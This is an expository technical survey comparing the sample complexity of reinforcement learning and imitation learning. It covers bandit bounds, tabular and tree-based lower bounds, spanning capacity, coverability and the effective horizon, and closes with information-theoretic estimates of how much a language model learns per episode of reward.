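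High confidence can also require more samples than it does with labels. In *Bandit Multiclass PAC Learning*, Zhang, Yang and Wang (2026) construct classes for which reducing the probability of failure δ multiplies the main term of the sample complexity by up to ln(1/δ), until that factor reaches the class's dimension. Many standard bounds only add ln(1/δ) to the main term.

### Noisy feedback

So far, one policy in the class has always been right, so a single contradiction could rule out a candidate. If even the best policy sometimes fails, the learner has to compare success rates. As with the expert who varies her turns, telling apart two rates that differ by ε takes on the order of 1/ε² observations. The same is true with labels, because the learner still has to compare error rates even when it sees every right answer.

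Erez, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Rates for Bandit PAC Multiclass Classification*, show that feedback on the guess alone need not raise the number of samples from order 1/ε² to A/ε² if each input has a single right answer. Their learner first guesses at random to collect some labels, and uses these to construct a mixture of candidate policies. It then draws half of its guesses from that mixture, which favours answers that good candidates propose, and makes the other half uniformly at random. Its guarantee is of order (A⁹ + 1/ε²)·log|Π|, so the factor A disappears when ε is small enough. But with ten actions, A⁹ is a billion, and 1/ε² exceeds that only when ε is below about 0.00003. At ordinary error levels, the guarantee is therefore weaker than one of order A/ε².

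The advantage also depends on not counting mistakes made during training. A companion paper, *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (2024), measures how many more mistakes the learner makes over T rounds than the best policy in the class. For classes with fewer than about √(AT) policies, the main term is √T with or without labels. For larger classes, which include any realistic neural network, the main term without labels rises to √(AT), which is √A times as large as with labels.

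In the general case, called a *contextual bandit*, every action has its own noisy reward, and several actions may be nearly as good as the best. Here the factor A is unavoidable even for small ε. The table gives the worst-case number of samples for a single decision, ignoring constants and lower-order terms.

| Type of reward | Learner sees the result of every action | Learner sees only the result of its own |
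|---|---|---|
| One right answer, no noise | log\|Π\|/ε | A·log\|Π\|/ε |
| One right answer, noisy | log\|Π\|/ε² | log\|Π\|/ε² for very small ε |
| A separate noisy reward for each action | log\|Π\|/ε² | A·log\|Π\|/ε² |

### Environments whose states can be listed

For longer tasks, the comparison is clearest in the tabular setting, where the learner cannot generalise from one state to another. Domingues, Ménard and colleagues (2021) proved in *Episodic Reinforcement Learning in Finite MDPs* that with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, if the transitions can differ from step to step, a reinforcement learner needs on the order of H³SA/ε² episodes in the worst case to come within ε of the best policy.

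The proof uses an environment that works like a collection of coins. The learner chooses when to leave the start, which of roughly S destinations to go to, and which of A actions to take there. A coin toss then determines whether it earns 1 at each step for much of the remaining episode or earns nothing. Every combination of time, destination and action has a fair coin, except one whose coin is slightly biased in the learner's favour. Since about H points are at stake, a bias of order ε/H makes that combination better by ε. Detecting such a bias takes about (H/ε)² tosses, and there are of order HSA combinations to test. Each episode provides one toss, so the learner needs of order H³SA/ε² episodes.

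Imitating a deterministic expert takes at most of order SH²/ε demonstrations, from the tabular bound in the previous section. The reward scales match: each step can earn up to 1 in both results, so the total can reach H. Dividing one bound by the other gives

(H³SA/ε²) / (SH²/ε) = HA/ε.

With S = 1,000, A = 10, H = 20, ε = 1 and constants set to one, reinforcement learning needs 80 million episodes and imitation learning needs 400,000 demonstrations, a factor of 200. The comparison assumes a near-optimal expert.

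The H in this ratio comes from the reward scale. An error of ε = 1 out of a possible 20 is 5% of the maximum reward, and with the error expressed as that share, the ratio is A/0.05, which is again 200. *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Li, Zhou and Zhang, 2025) uses this convention, so it lists the imitation bound as SH/ε. If the tolerated error stays a fixed share of the maximum reward, a longer task raises both sample requirements but leaves their ratio unchanged.

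The factor A is absent from the imitation bound because a demonstration shows the expert's action, however many alternatives there are. It can reappear when the demonstrations don't record actions. Rajaraman and colleagues cite FAIL, an algorithm that learns only from the states the expert visited, whose guarantee requires on the order of SAH⁵/ε² demonstrations. This is an upper bound for one algorithm, so it doesn't prove that the factor is unavoidable when actions aren't recorded.

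The factor of 200 compares two worst cases, and the gap in a particular environment can be quite different. In the coin environment, an expert who knows the biased combination reveals it in a single demonstration, while the reinforcement learner still needs 80 million episodes.

### Where the extra 1/ε comes from

The imitator of a deterministic expert needs more recordings only to encounter the states it has missed, which accounts for its single factor of 1/ε. The reinforcement learner has to encounter them too, but it can't identify the best action from a single visit, because a good action can turn out badly by chance. It has to repeat each action and average the results, which adds the second factor of 1/ε.

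The number of episodes a learner must average over depends on the variance of the rewards. Suppose each episode either passes or fails, and the learner must estimate a policy's success rate to within 0.05. If the true rate is 50%, the variance is 0.25 and the estimate takes about 0.25/0.05² = 100 episodes. If the true rate is 99%, the variance is about 0.01 and four episodes are enough. Li and colleagues prove a similar bound for a learner that has demonstrations and can practice in the environment but receives no rewards. The leading term in the number of practice episodes is proportional to the variance of the total reward divided by ε², where ε is the allowed error, so it shrinks as the environment becomes more predictable.

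If every episode starts in the same state and neither transitions nor rewards are random, the learner no longer needs to average over repeated trials. It can return to any state it has reached before by repeating the same actions, then try a new action there. There are at most HSA combinations of step, state and action, and each episode can test at least one new one, so the learner needs at most HSA episodes. In the example, that is 200,000 episodes instead of 80 million. But imitation also needs fewer samples, since a single demonstration now shows the expert's whole route. Removing the randomness therefore removes the extra 1/ε, but not the whole gap between the two methods.

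The extra factor can also disappear from the comparison because imitation becomes harder. If the expert makes random choices that affect the reward, the imitator can also need on the order of 1/ε² samples.

In all these tabular results, the gap is polynomial, meaning that H, S, A and 1/ε appear only as fixed powers. This holds even for a learner that has to learn the transitions of a noisy environment from scratch. Li and colleagues' comparison includes MB-TAIL, an imitation algorithm that learns the transitions through its own practice. On the scale used here, it needs of order H^(3/2)·S/ε demonstrations and H³S²A/ε² practice episodes. In the example, learning the transitions reduces the demonstrations from 400,000 to about 89,000 but requires 80 billion practice episodes. Doubling the horizon multiplies that number of episodes by only eight.

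These counts are manageable only if S, the number of states, is small. Many routes through a town pass through the same junctions, so a learner can use what it finds on one drive on others. But a language model's state is all the text so far, so every different text is a different state, and S grows exponentially with the length of the answer.

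## Exponential search when reward comes only at the end

If routes through an environment never rejoin after they split, the number of states grows exponentially with the horizon, and so can the number of episodes that reinforcement learning needs.

### The binary tree

Suppose every junction in a town offers two roads, left and right, and roads that split never rejoin. After H turns, the driver reaches one of 2^H dead ends. One is the address she is looking for and gives a reward of 1, while the others give 0. She receives no reward on the way, and she cannot tell from what she sees whether she is getting closer. This layout is a *binary tree*, and the dead ends are its *leaves*.

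With H = 20, the tree has 1,048,576 leaves. A driver who never tries the same leaf twice needs about 524,000 episodes on average. One who turns at random and keeps no records needs about 1,049,000, so a perfect memory only halves the search. An imitator needs one demonstration, because it records the expert's 20 turns and repeats them.

With H = 40, there are about 1.1 trillion leaves, and the search takes about 550 billion episodes on average. At a thousand episodes per second, that is about 17 years, compared with about nine minutes for H = 20. The imitator still needs one demonstration, now 40 turns long.

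This is the same guessing game as the question with 100,000 possible answers, except that each guess is a complete route. With A options at each of H junctions, there are A^H possible routes, so each added junction multiplies the number of routes by A.

The lack of feedback during the drive matters as much as the number of routes. If a bell rang after every correct turn, our driver would need at most 20 episodes to find a route of 20 turns, because each episode would reveal at least one more correct turn.

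### Why no search strategy does better

Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019), in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, prove that cleverness cannot shorten this search by much. Suppose an algorithm finds the rewarded leaf with probability at least 0.9, wherever that leaf is. The proof that it needs about 0.9 · 2^H episodes in the worst case has four steps:

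1. Put the reward at a leaf chosen uniformly at random. An algorithm that succeeds with probability 0.9 for every position of the reward also succeeds with probability 0.9 on average over the positions.
2. The algorithm may use random numbers to choose its routes. If we fix those numbers in advance, it becomes deterministic. The original success rate is an average over all the ways of fixing them, so at least one of the resulting deterministic algorithms succeeds for at least 90% of the positions.
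3. Until this deterministic algorithm finds the reward, it gets the same feedback after every episode, namely 0. Its choices depend only on that feedback, so it tries the same list of leaves in the same order wherever the reward is.
4. If the list has m leaves, the algorithm can succeed only for those m positions, plus one more if it finishes with an untested guess. Therefore m + 1 must be at least 0.9 · 2^H.

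For H = 20, the learner must be prepared to run about 944,000 episodes to have a 90% chance of success, which is more than the average of 524,000.

Lowering the target success rate helps very little. Even if the target is to reach the address on only 10% of drives, a single policy can meet it for at most ten of the more than one million leaves, because each one takes up a tenth of the policy's probability.

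The proof doesn't require the learner to be ignorant of the town, so Du and colleagues state their lower bounds for a learner that has a complete map and can start from any junction. This learner knows where every road leads but still has to find out which dead end gives the reward.

### Formal separations

In several theorems based on the tree, imitation needs a polynomial number of samples and every reinforcement learning algorithm needs an exponential number. The theorems differ in what the expert provides.

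*Deeply AggreVaTeD* (Sun, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2017) studies interactive imitation with an expert that can report the *cost-to-go* of each action in any state the learner reaches. This is the total cost the learner will incur if it takes that action and the expert then takes over. The expert might be a planning program that is too slow to use after training, or one that has access to the correct answers during training. The paper constructs an environment where learning from such an expert takes exponentially fewer samples than any reinforcement learning algorithm needs.

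In our tree, the expert would report a cost of 0 for the correct first turn and 1 for the wrong one. Even a learner that changes its policy only between drives would get at least one more turn right after each drive, so it would know the whole route after at most 20 drives.

An imitator can avoid the exponential search even if it sees only the states an optimal expert passes through, and not the expert's actions. *Provably Efficient Imitation Learning from Observation Alone* (Sun, Vemula and colleagues, 2019), which introduced the algorithm FAIL, proves this in Proposition 4.1 for a family of environments with two actions, deterministic transitions and 2^H − 1 states. After on the order of 2^H/ε² episodes, any reinforcement learning algorithm still has at most a two-thirds chance of returning a policy within ε of the best. An imitator with one recording of the expert's states finds the optimal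 policy after on the order of H practice episodes.

In the tree, the imitator can do this without any reward by comparing its own path with the recording. It takes the left road at the first junction and checks whether it arrives at the next junction in the recording. If it doesn't, the right road must be correct, and it moves on to the second junction in the next episode. The reinforcement learner's factor of 1/ε² comes from comparing noisy rewards, as in the coin environment of the previous section. With H = 20 and ε = 0.1, 2^H/ε² is about 105 million, ignoring constants.

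Du and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning can need exponentially more samples than imitation learning from ordinary demonstrations. A learner in the tree may fail only because it lacks a description of the states that would let it generalise from one junction to another. In their Theorem 4.3, the learner has such a description. It receives d numerical *features* for each state and action, and the best policy at each step is a linear function of them. The best action outscores the other by a fixed margin in every state, and the transitions are deterministic and known to the learner. Any algorithm that comes within 1/4 of the best policy with probability 0.9 still needs a number of episodes of order min(2^H, 2^d), whereas behaviour cloning needs only a polynomial number of demonstrations of the optimal policy.

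### Why a good representation does not remove the difficulty

A simpler version of the theorem, without the margin, illustrates the problem. Every left turn has the feature +1 and every right turn has the feature −1. The best policy for each step is a single sign, plus for left and minus for right, so a complete policy is a list of H signs. For H = 20, the policy class Π contains the best policy, and log|Π| is only about 14. One demonstration reveals all 20 signs, but a reinforcement learner has to guess the whole list correctly before it sees any reward.

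To obtain a margin in every state, Du and colleagues change the rewards at the leaves. Always turning left gives a reward of 1/2, and each right turn lowers the reward by 1/(2H). One leaf, which may be anywhere, gives a reward of 1 instead. The rewards at the other leaves only teach the learner to turn left and contain no information about where this leaf is, so the learner has to search for it as before.

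The features in this version place the states at points on a sphere, spread out so that a flat boundary can separate any one state from the rest. At each step, the best policy either turns left in every state or turns right in exactly one, and a linear rule can express both. When the learner has labels, a large margin limits its mistakes, as it did for the Perceptron. But the reinforcement learner cannot get the crucial label until it has found the special leaf.

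Features that predict rewards slightly inaccurately have the same weakness. The *optimal value function* Q\*(x, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state x and acting optimally from then on. Suppose a weighted sum of the features predicts it to within an error δ. A space with many dimensions can hold an enormous number of vectors that are almost at right angles to each other, so each state can have its own vector of features. If the weights equal the vector of the rewarded state, the weighted sum is 1 there and at most δ in size everywhere else. For H = 20 and δ = 0.1, the construction of Du and colleagues needs about 22,000 features to describe more than a million leaves, but choosing the weights still requires knowing which leaf has the reward.

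Randomly chosen vectors usually have this property, so Du and colleagues argue that almost all features lead to a hard problem. This shows that hard features are common when the environment is a tree with one hidden reward, but not that such environments are common.

The result for the tree would change if the features could predict values perfectly. The features would need about as many dimensions as there are leaves to describe every possible position of the reward without error. Du and colleagues cite a theorem by Wen and Van Roy (2013) showing that reinforcement learning needs a number of samples only polynomial in d and H when optimal values are exactly linear in the features and transitions and rewards are deterministic. In 2019, nobody knew whether exact linearity was also enough in random environments.

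Two 2021 papers showed that a learner can need exponentially many samples even when the optimal action-value function is linear in known features. Weisz, Amortila and Szepesvári proved this in *Exponential Lower Bounds for Planning in MDPs With Linearly-Realizable Optimal Action-Value Functions*, even for a learner with a simulator. Their lower bound is exponential in the smaller of the feature dimension d and the horizon H, and their construction uses a very large number of actions. Wang, Wang and Kakade, in *An Exponential Lower Bound for Linearly-Realizable MDPs with Constant Suboptimality Gap*, added the condition that the best action in every state beats the others by a fixed amount. Under this condition, a learner with a simulator needs only polynomially many samples, but one restricted to ordinary episodes can still need exponentially many.

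### How many policies one episode can test

The tree has an unusually simple policy class, but we can also compare the two methods for a general class. With a pass-or-fail reward and a deterministic expert, imitation needs of order log|Π|/ε demonstrations. The corresponding number of episodes for reinforcement learning in the worst case is about

min(|Π|, A^H) · log|Π|/ε².

The number of demonstrations an imitator needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate policies, because each demonstration tests every candidate at once. An episode of reinforcement learning tests only the policies that would have taken the same turns, so a failed drive down one route in the tree gives no information about a policy that would have taken another.

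*When is Agnostic Reinforcement Learning Statistically Tractable?* (Jia, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways to evaluate all the policies in a class. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Episodes |
|---|---|
| Run each policy separately and compare average rewards | \|Π\|/ε² |
| Act at random and reuse each episode for every policy that agrees with it | A^H/ε² |
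| Learn about each state and action, as in the tabular setting | HSA/ε² |

The second method works because a sequence of random actions matches any given deterministic policy with probability 1/A^H. To estimate a policy's value, the learner adds up the rewards from the episodes that match it, multiplies by A^H and divides by the total number of episodes. This estimate is correct on average but very noisy when matches are rare. The formula includes log|Π| because the estimates for all the policies must be accurate at the same time, and 1/ε² because the number of samples needed to measure a noisy average to within ε grows in proportion to 1/ε².

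With a class of 2²⁰ policies and an error of ε = 0.1, the formula gives about 44,000 episodes for a task with five two-way decisions, where A^H is 32, and about 1.5 billion for a task with 20 such decisions. Imitation needs about 140 demonstrations in both cases.

Jia and colleagues also restate a lower bound by Krishnamurthy, Agarwal and Langford (2016), which shows that for some policy classes, no method can use far fewer samples than the most sample-efficient of the three, even with a simulator. In the worst case, reinforcement learning therefore needs about min(|Π|, A^H)/ε times as many samples as imitation learning, unless the number of states is small.

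### Spanning capacity

Some large policy classes are much easier to search. One example is the class of all policies that go straight on at every junction except one, where they turn left. If the town has a million junctions, the class has a million policies. But a drive under any of them contains at most one left turn, so a driver who makes 20 decisions from a fixed start in a town without randomness has only 21 possible routes. She can try them all in 21 drives, going straight on throughout one and turning left at a different step in each of the others.

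Jia and colleagues turn this idea into a measure of the policy class Π, its *spanning capacity* C. In an environment with deterministic transitions and a fixed start, the policies in Π can reach a certain number of different state-action pairs at each step. C is the largest such number over all these environments and all steps. For the class with one left turn, C is H + 1. For any class, C is at most the smallest of |Π|, A^H and SA.

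The lower bound comes from placing a reward on one of the C reachable pairs in the environment that gives the largest count. Each episode visits only one pair at that step, so the learner may have to check nearly all of them, which takes at least on the order of C/ε² samples when rewards are noisy. Jia and colleagues prove that a learner with a simulator needs at most about H · C · log|Π|/ε² samples, so the spanning capacity determines the difficulty of a class up to a factor of H · log|Π|. The same bounds hold for ordinary episodes if the transitions are deterministic.

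With random transitions and no simulator, a small spanning capacity isn't always enough. Jia and colleagues construct an environment of 2^(2H) combination locks, each with its own correct sequence of actions. Every episode starts at a randomly chosen lock, so the learner practically never gets to try the same one twice. A simulator would let it return to an earlier lock. Further restrictions on the policy class can also solve the problem, for example if every policy differs from a small set of core policies in only a few states.

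For many policy classes, however, the spanning capacity is itself exponential. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari, 2025) gives linear policies as an example. A neural network that can represent all linear policies has at least the same capacity, so this measure gives little reason to expect that the policies developers use can be learned from few samples.

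### Favourable environments and policy-only learners

Spanning capacity assumes the worst environment for a class. *Coverability* measures how difficult it is to explore one particular environment. For each step h, choose a reference distribution μ_h over the states. If d_h^π(x) is the probability that policy π is in state x at step h, then

C_cov = min over μ of max over π, h and x of d_h^π(x)/μ_h(x).

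The coverability is small if a single distribution gives reasonable weight to every place that any policy is likely to visit. In a town of 100 junctions, the uniform distribution gives each junction a weight of 1/100, and no policy can be at a junction with probability above 1, so the coverability is at most 100, however many routes there are. In the tree with H = 20, for each of the million leaves, some policy reaches it with certainty. Any reference distribution must give at least one leaf a weight of a millionth or less, so the coverability is about a million. Jia and colleagues prove that the spanning capacity of a class equals its largest coverability over all environments.

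Krishnamurthy and colleagues prove that low coverability does not guarantee that a learner with only a policy class will need few episodes. Their environment is a lock with two underlying situations at each step and a coverability of only 2. In driving terms, the driver is either on the right road or off it. One of two turns at each junction keeps her on it, and a single mistake takes her off it for good. If she could recognise the two situations, she would see at once which turn was wrong and could solve the lock in a polynomial number of episodes. But every junction presents a view she has never seen before, so she can't tell which situation she is in. She can learn only from the reward at the end, and as in the binary tree, the number of episodes she needs grows exponentially with the number of junctions.

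The number of samples needed is exponential in the horizon H, even with a simulator that accepts any state and action. Observations from off the correct path outnumber those on it by 2^H to 1, so choosing one at random almost never returns the learner to that path. The proof covers deterministic algorithms that return a policy from the policy class Π. Krishnamurthy and colleagues interpret the result as formalizing researchers' saying that policy learning methods cannot explore.

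An exploratory starting distribution can avoid this exponential search. Suppose the driver can begin some of her episodes just before the last turn, and that half of these starts are on the right road. She can then learn the last turn in a few attempts. Next, she can start one turn earlier, use what she has learned for the final turn, and continue backwards to the beginning. Policy Search by Dynamic Programming (PSDP), an older algorithm, uses this idea to replace one search over A^H sequences with H separate single-decision problems.

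PSDP needs a number of samples polynomial in H, A, 1/ε, log|Π| and the *concentrability* of the starting distribution μ, the largest ratio in the formula above for that μ. It also requires *policy completeness*, which means that for every policy in Π and every step, Π must contain the rule that picks the best action at that step, assuming the policy makes all later decisions. Otherwise, a poor choice at a late step can cause the learner to misjudge earlier choices.

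Good starting states alone are not always enough. Krishnamurthy and colleagues add a second road, which a normal drive can never reach. It mirrors the right road, but its final rewards are reversed. If the learner starts on the two roads equally often, their rewards cancel out, and every fixed sequence of turns appears to succeed half the time. The learner again needs exponentially many samples, even though the concentrability is only 6. In this example, Π doesn't contain the best policy. *An Incomplete Theory for RL* lists as an open problem whether good starting states are enough when Π does contain it.

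Krishnamurthy and colleagues also show how to drop the policy completeness assumption. A learner with a good starting distribution that can return to states it has already seen can try both final turns from the same view and work out which road it is on. For environments with a small number of underlying situations, their algorithm uses this to learn from a polynomial number of samples with any policy class, under a somewhat stricter condition on the starting distribution.

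### Conditions for polynomial reinforcement learning

Even without special starting states, a learner can avoid exponential search if it has a class of value functions or of complete models of the environment. These classes contain more information than a policy class because they describe rewards as well as actions.

Value functions let the learner check predictions step by step. A candidate value function's prediction before a turn should equal the reward for that turn plus its best prediction at the next junction. The learner follows the most optimistic candidate that its data have not ruled out. It then either earns the reward that the candidate predicted or finds a step where the prediction was wrong. Low coverability limits how many times the learner can find such an error.

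Random transitions complicate the check, because a mismatch after one drive may be bad luck. The usual remedy is to assume *Bellman completeness*, which means that if we take any function in the class and calculate the correct prediction one step earlier, the result is also in the class. The learner can then estimate the average instead of relying on single outcomes. As *An Incomplete Theory for RL* explains, Xie and colleagues introduced coverability in 2022 and proved that, together with Bellman completeness, it lets reinforcement learning succeed with a polynomial number of samples.

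The same post argues that Bellman completeness is a peculiar requirement. A class that satisfies it can stop doing so when one function is added, whereas a class that contains the right value function still contains it after any addition. A larger neural network is therefore not necessarily closer to meeting the condition. Low coverability and a class containing the optimal value function are enough if the learner can return to earlier states, but nobody has proved whether they are enough on their own.

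The corresponding condition for models is simpler. If the class 𝓜 of candidate models contains the true environment, the number of episodes needed is polynomial in the coverability and log|𝓜|. This is consistent with both hard examples, because in each of them one of these two quantities is exponential in H.

| | Binary tree | Lock with unfamiliar views |
|---|---|---|
| log\|Π\| | Proportional to H | Proportional to H |
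| Coverability | 2^H | 2 |
| log\|𝓜\| | Proportional to H | Exponential in H |

The tree has too many leaves to visit, even though a model of it only has to specify which leaf gives the reward. The lock has few situations to visit, but a model of it must specify which situation each of exponentially many views belongs to. Neither problem can be detected from the size of the policy class.

### How often real tasks resemble the tree

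All these lower bounds describe the worst case. Sun and colleagues say their 2019 result applies to environments they designed for the proof, which is standard for lower bounds. The result shows that no algorithm can guarantee polynomial search in every environment, but it does not show how much search an ordinary task requires.

Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) observe in *Bridging RL Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that a learner can often recognise a good action by taking it and then acting at random. If good actions lead to better results on average even when the rest of the episode is random, the learner can work out one decision at a time.

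Suppose the tree still has 20 turns and a single reward at the end, but the reward is now the share of turns that were correct. A driver who chooses her first turn and makes the other 19 at random earns 0.05 more on average if the first turn is right. The random turns give her reward a standard deviation of about 0.11. After 100 drives with each first turn, she can identify the better one with high confidence. She then keeps that turn and does the same for the next. Finding the whole route takes 20 · 2 · 100 = 4,000 episodes, although the tree has more than a million leaves.

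In general, the learner may have to try every sequence of k actions and finish each one at random m times before it commits to the first action. Repeating this for each of the H actions takes H · A^k · m episodes. Laidlaw and colleagues define the *effective horizon* as the smallest value of k + log_A(m) for which the procedure works, so the number of episodes is H · A^(effective horizon). In the example with graded rewards, k = 1 and m = 100 give an effective horizon of at most about 7.6. With one rewarded leaf, random finishes almost always earn 0, so the effective horizon is close to the full 20.

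Laidlaw and colleagues calculated this measure for 155 deterministic environments from common benchmarks. It predicted the performance of two standard algorithms, PPO and DQN, better than earlier theoretical bounds did. Deep reinforcement learning tended to succeed where the best action under random play was also the best action overall, and to fail where it was not. This explains why many benchmark tasks are manageable, but because the environments all came from benchmarks, it doesn't show how common such tasks are elsewhere.

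Tasks with all-or-nothing scoring can still resemble the tree. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a language model that must solve n sub-problems and earns a reward only if all of them are right. If it solves each one independently with probability q, it earns the reward with probability q^n. The ratio of the average policy-gradient update to its random variation is then of order q^(n/2), so the model needs on the order of 1/q^n episodes before the average update stands out from the noise.

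Fu and colleagues tested this on synthetic tasks whose length they could vary. In one, the model had to solve several independent arithmetic puzzles. In another, it had to apply a series of operations to a matrix, each using the previous result. When the model was rewarded only for complete success, the number of episodes GRPO needed grew exponentially with the number of sub-problems.

The rate of this growth depends on q, not on the size of the vocabulary, and it is higher when q is lower. If q is 0.5, a task with 20 sub-problems needs about a million attempts per success, as in the tree. If q is 0.9, the same task needs about eight attempts, and a task with 100 sub-problems needs about 38,000. If q is 0.99, the task with 100 sub-problems needs about three. Training raises q, so later successes take fewer attempts than the first.

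## How much information one episode of reward carries

The exponential search also follows from counting information. A pass-or-fail reward has only two possible values, so it carries at most one bit, and far less when failure was almost certain. A demonstration of the same episode can carry many bits. Several writers have used this difference to estimate how much less a language model can learn per hour of computing from rewards than from text.

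### Bits from a reward and bits from a label

In information theory, the less likely an outcome is, the more information it carries. An outcome with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so the result of a fair coin toss carries 1 bit and an outcome with a 1 in 1,024 chance carries 10 bits.

Suppose a learner guesses the answer to a question, choosing each answer as often as it believes that answer to be right. Let p be the probability it gives to the right one. Seeing the right answer gives the learner −log₂ p bits. If it hears only whether its guess was right, it gets −log₂ p bits with probability p and −log₂(1 − p) bits otherwise. The average is

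h(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p).

| Pass rate p | Bits from a pass-or-fail reward | Bits from the right answer | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 6.6 | 82 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00018 | 16.6 | 92,000 |

The last row corresponds to the earlier question with 100,000 equally likely answers, where a wrong guess gives the learner only 0.000014 bits. Because h(p) equals h(1 − p), a learner that succeeds 99% of the time also gets only 0.08 bits per attempt.

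### From bits to episodes

In the binary tree of the previous section, picking out one of the 2^H leaves takes H bits. A random attempt succeeds with probability 1/2^H and yields about H/2^H bits, so the learner needs about 2^H attempts to collect all H bits. With H = 20, each attempt yields about 0.00002 bits and the learner needs about a million attempts, while a single demonstration supplies all 20 bits, one per turn.

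This calculation is rough, because a driver who never repeats a leaf needs only half as many attempts. But it shows that the difficulty comes from the question each episode answers, rather than from yes-or-no answers as such. An episode tells our driver only whether the address is at one particular leaf, and the answer is nearly always no. If she could instead ask whether the address lies in the left half of the town, and keep halving the area that remains, 20 answers would be enough.

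*Policy Information Capacity* measures how difficult a task is with a similar quantity, the mutual information between a policy's parameters and the total reward of an episode. This is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. For routes chosen uniformly at random in the tree, it is h(1/2^H), the same 0.00002 bits.

### Noise in the policy gradient

Policy gradient algorithms don't count bits, but a low pass rate slows them down in the same way. Take a single choice between a right and a wrong action, and let one parameter θ set the probability of the right action, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The learner acts once, receives a reward R of 1 or 0, and estimates which way to move θ by

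g = R · d log π(a)/dθ.

After the right action, R is 1 and the derivative is 1 − p. After the wrong action, R is 0 and so is g. The estimate is therefore 1 − p with probability p and 0 otherwise, which gives

- mean: p(1 − p)
- variance: p(1 − p)³
- variance divided by the squared mean: (1 − p)/p.

Averaging over n episodes divides this last ratio by n. For the standard deviation to be at most half the mean, n must be at least 4(1 − p)/p. This means 4 episodes at a pass rate of 0.5, 396 at 0.01 and about 400,000 at 0.00001. A learner with labels gets the value 1 − p from every example, without noise.

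GRPO and similar algorithms reduce noise in the gradient estimate by subtracting an average reward, so that failures also move the parameters. With two actions, subtracting the right constant removes the noise completely, because a failure shows that the other action is correct. But with A equally likely actions, each with its own parameter, the best constant lowers the ratio of the estimate's variance to its squared mean only from A − 1 to A − 2, so the number of episodes needed still grows as 1/p, where p is the probability of success.

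### Information per unit of compute

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated that switching from pretraining to reinforcement learning cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

For pretraining, Ord starts with the size of the vocabulary. Identifying one of 100,000 tokens takes about 16 bits. Once a model has learned how common each token is, about 11 bits remain. For most of training, the model can also use the preceding text to predict the next token, which Ord estimates leaves about 3 bits.

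For reinforcement learning, Ord allows one bit per episode, so the information per token depends on the episode's length. DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, used about 12,000 tokens on a competition mathematics problem, so he takes 10,000 as reasonable for models of that generation. For software tasks that take a person an hour or more, he guesses a million. One bit per 10,000 tokens is 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less than 3 bits per token. With a million tokens, the factor is 3 million, which Ord rounds to a million. A factor of 1,000 would require episodes of only about 330 tokens.

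Ord counts the same computation per token for both kinds of training. This somewhat favours reinforcement learning, because the model has to generate its episodes one token at a time, which uses the hardware less efficiently than processing existing text.

An episode also carries one bit only if the pass rate is 50%, as Ord mentions in a footnote. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made the pass rate central to his version of the argument. At a pass rate of 1%, an episode of 10,000 tokens carries 0.08 bits, and the factor rises from 30,000 to about 370,000. Patel also assumed that each tenfold increase in the pass rate takes about the same amount of compute. Under that assumption, a model trained on rewards from scratch would spend most of its training at pass rates where it learns almost nothing.

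Readers found a mistake in Patel's comparison of h(p) with −log₂ p. The first is an average over success and failure, while the second describes only the case in which the answer the learner favoured turns out to be right. The comparison therefore wrongly suggests that a reward carries more information than a label when the pass rate is above 50% (0.47 bits against 0.15 at p = 0.9). A fair comparison averages both over every answer the learner thinks possible. If the learner gives three answers probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a label carries 1.49 bits on average, and a reward for a guess drawn from the same probabilities carries 0.91. The reward can never carry more than the label, because anyone who knows the right answer also knows whether the guess was right. With only two possible answers, they carry the same amount.

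The correction doesn't change the low end of the scale, which is what matters for Patel's conclusion. His assumption about compute is less secure, because scaling laws describe how a model's loss falls with compute, not how its pass rate rises. Some readers argued that the error rate would be the better scale for competent models.

### Why the ceiling may mislead

These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Ord warns that a model doesn't necessarily learn more from the method with the higher limit.

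He checks the pretraining figure against GPT-4, which he takes to have about 10¹² parameters, occupying about 3×10¹³ bits, and to have trained on about 10¹³ tokens. That leaves 3 bits of space per token, matching his estimate of what each token provides. However, a parameter stores far less than the space it occupies. Tan, Du and Feng (2026), in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, trained a small language model on random sequences, which a model can predict only by memorising them, and found that it stored about 4 bits per parameter. At that rate, GPT-4 would have room for only 0.4 bits per token, so the check fails by a factor of about eight. Even at 0.4 bits per token, pretraining would still be ahead by a factor of 4,000 for episodes of 10,000 tokens.

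Tan and colleagues also measured how much information a model stores under each kind of training. They trained a model on three-digit additions, once with supervised learning and once with GRPO, and both versions reached about 94% accuracy. They then compared how well each version predicted the answers to its own training problems and to unseen ones. After a correction for differences in difficulty, the supervised model had stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training problems, and the GRPO model about 57. The ratio is about three, far below the thousands in Ord's estimate. However, the answers were only a few tokens long and the model already got 77% of them right before this training, so this is close to the best case for learning from rewards.

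A learner also observes more than the reward. A driver who fails to find the address may still learn that one road is a dead end and another leads to the river, and a model that fails a programming task may have read pages of error messages and tool outputs. A plain policy gradient ignores most of this. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives the update for an episode as the sum of ∇ log π(y_t) over the tokens y_t that the model wrote, multiplied by the reward. An error message affects this update only as context for the model's own tokens, and it has no effect if the reward is 0.

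A learner that also predicted its observations could learn from them. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu et al.) treats the choice of what information to seek and what to retain as part of an agent's design. How much predicting observations would help depends on the environment, and it would not help at all in the binary tree.

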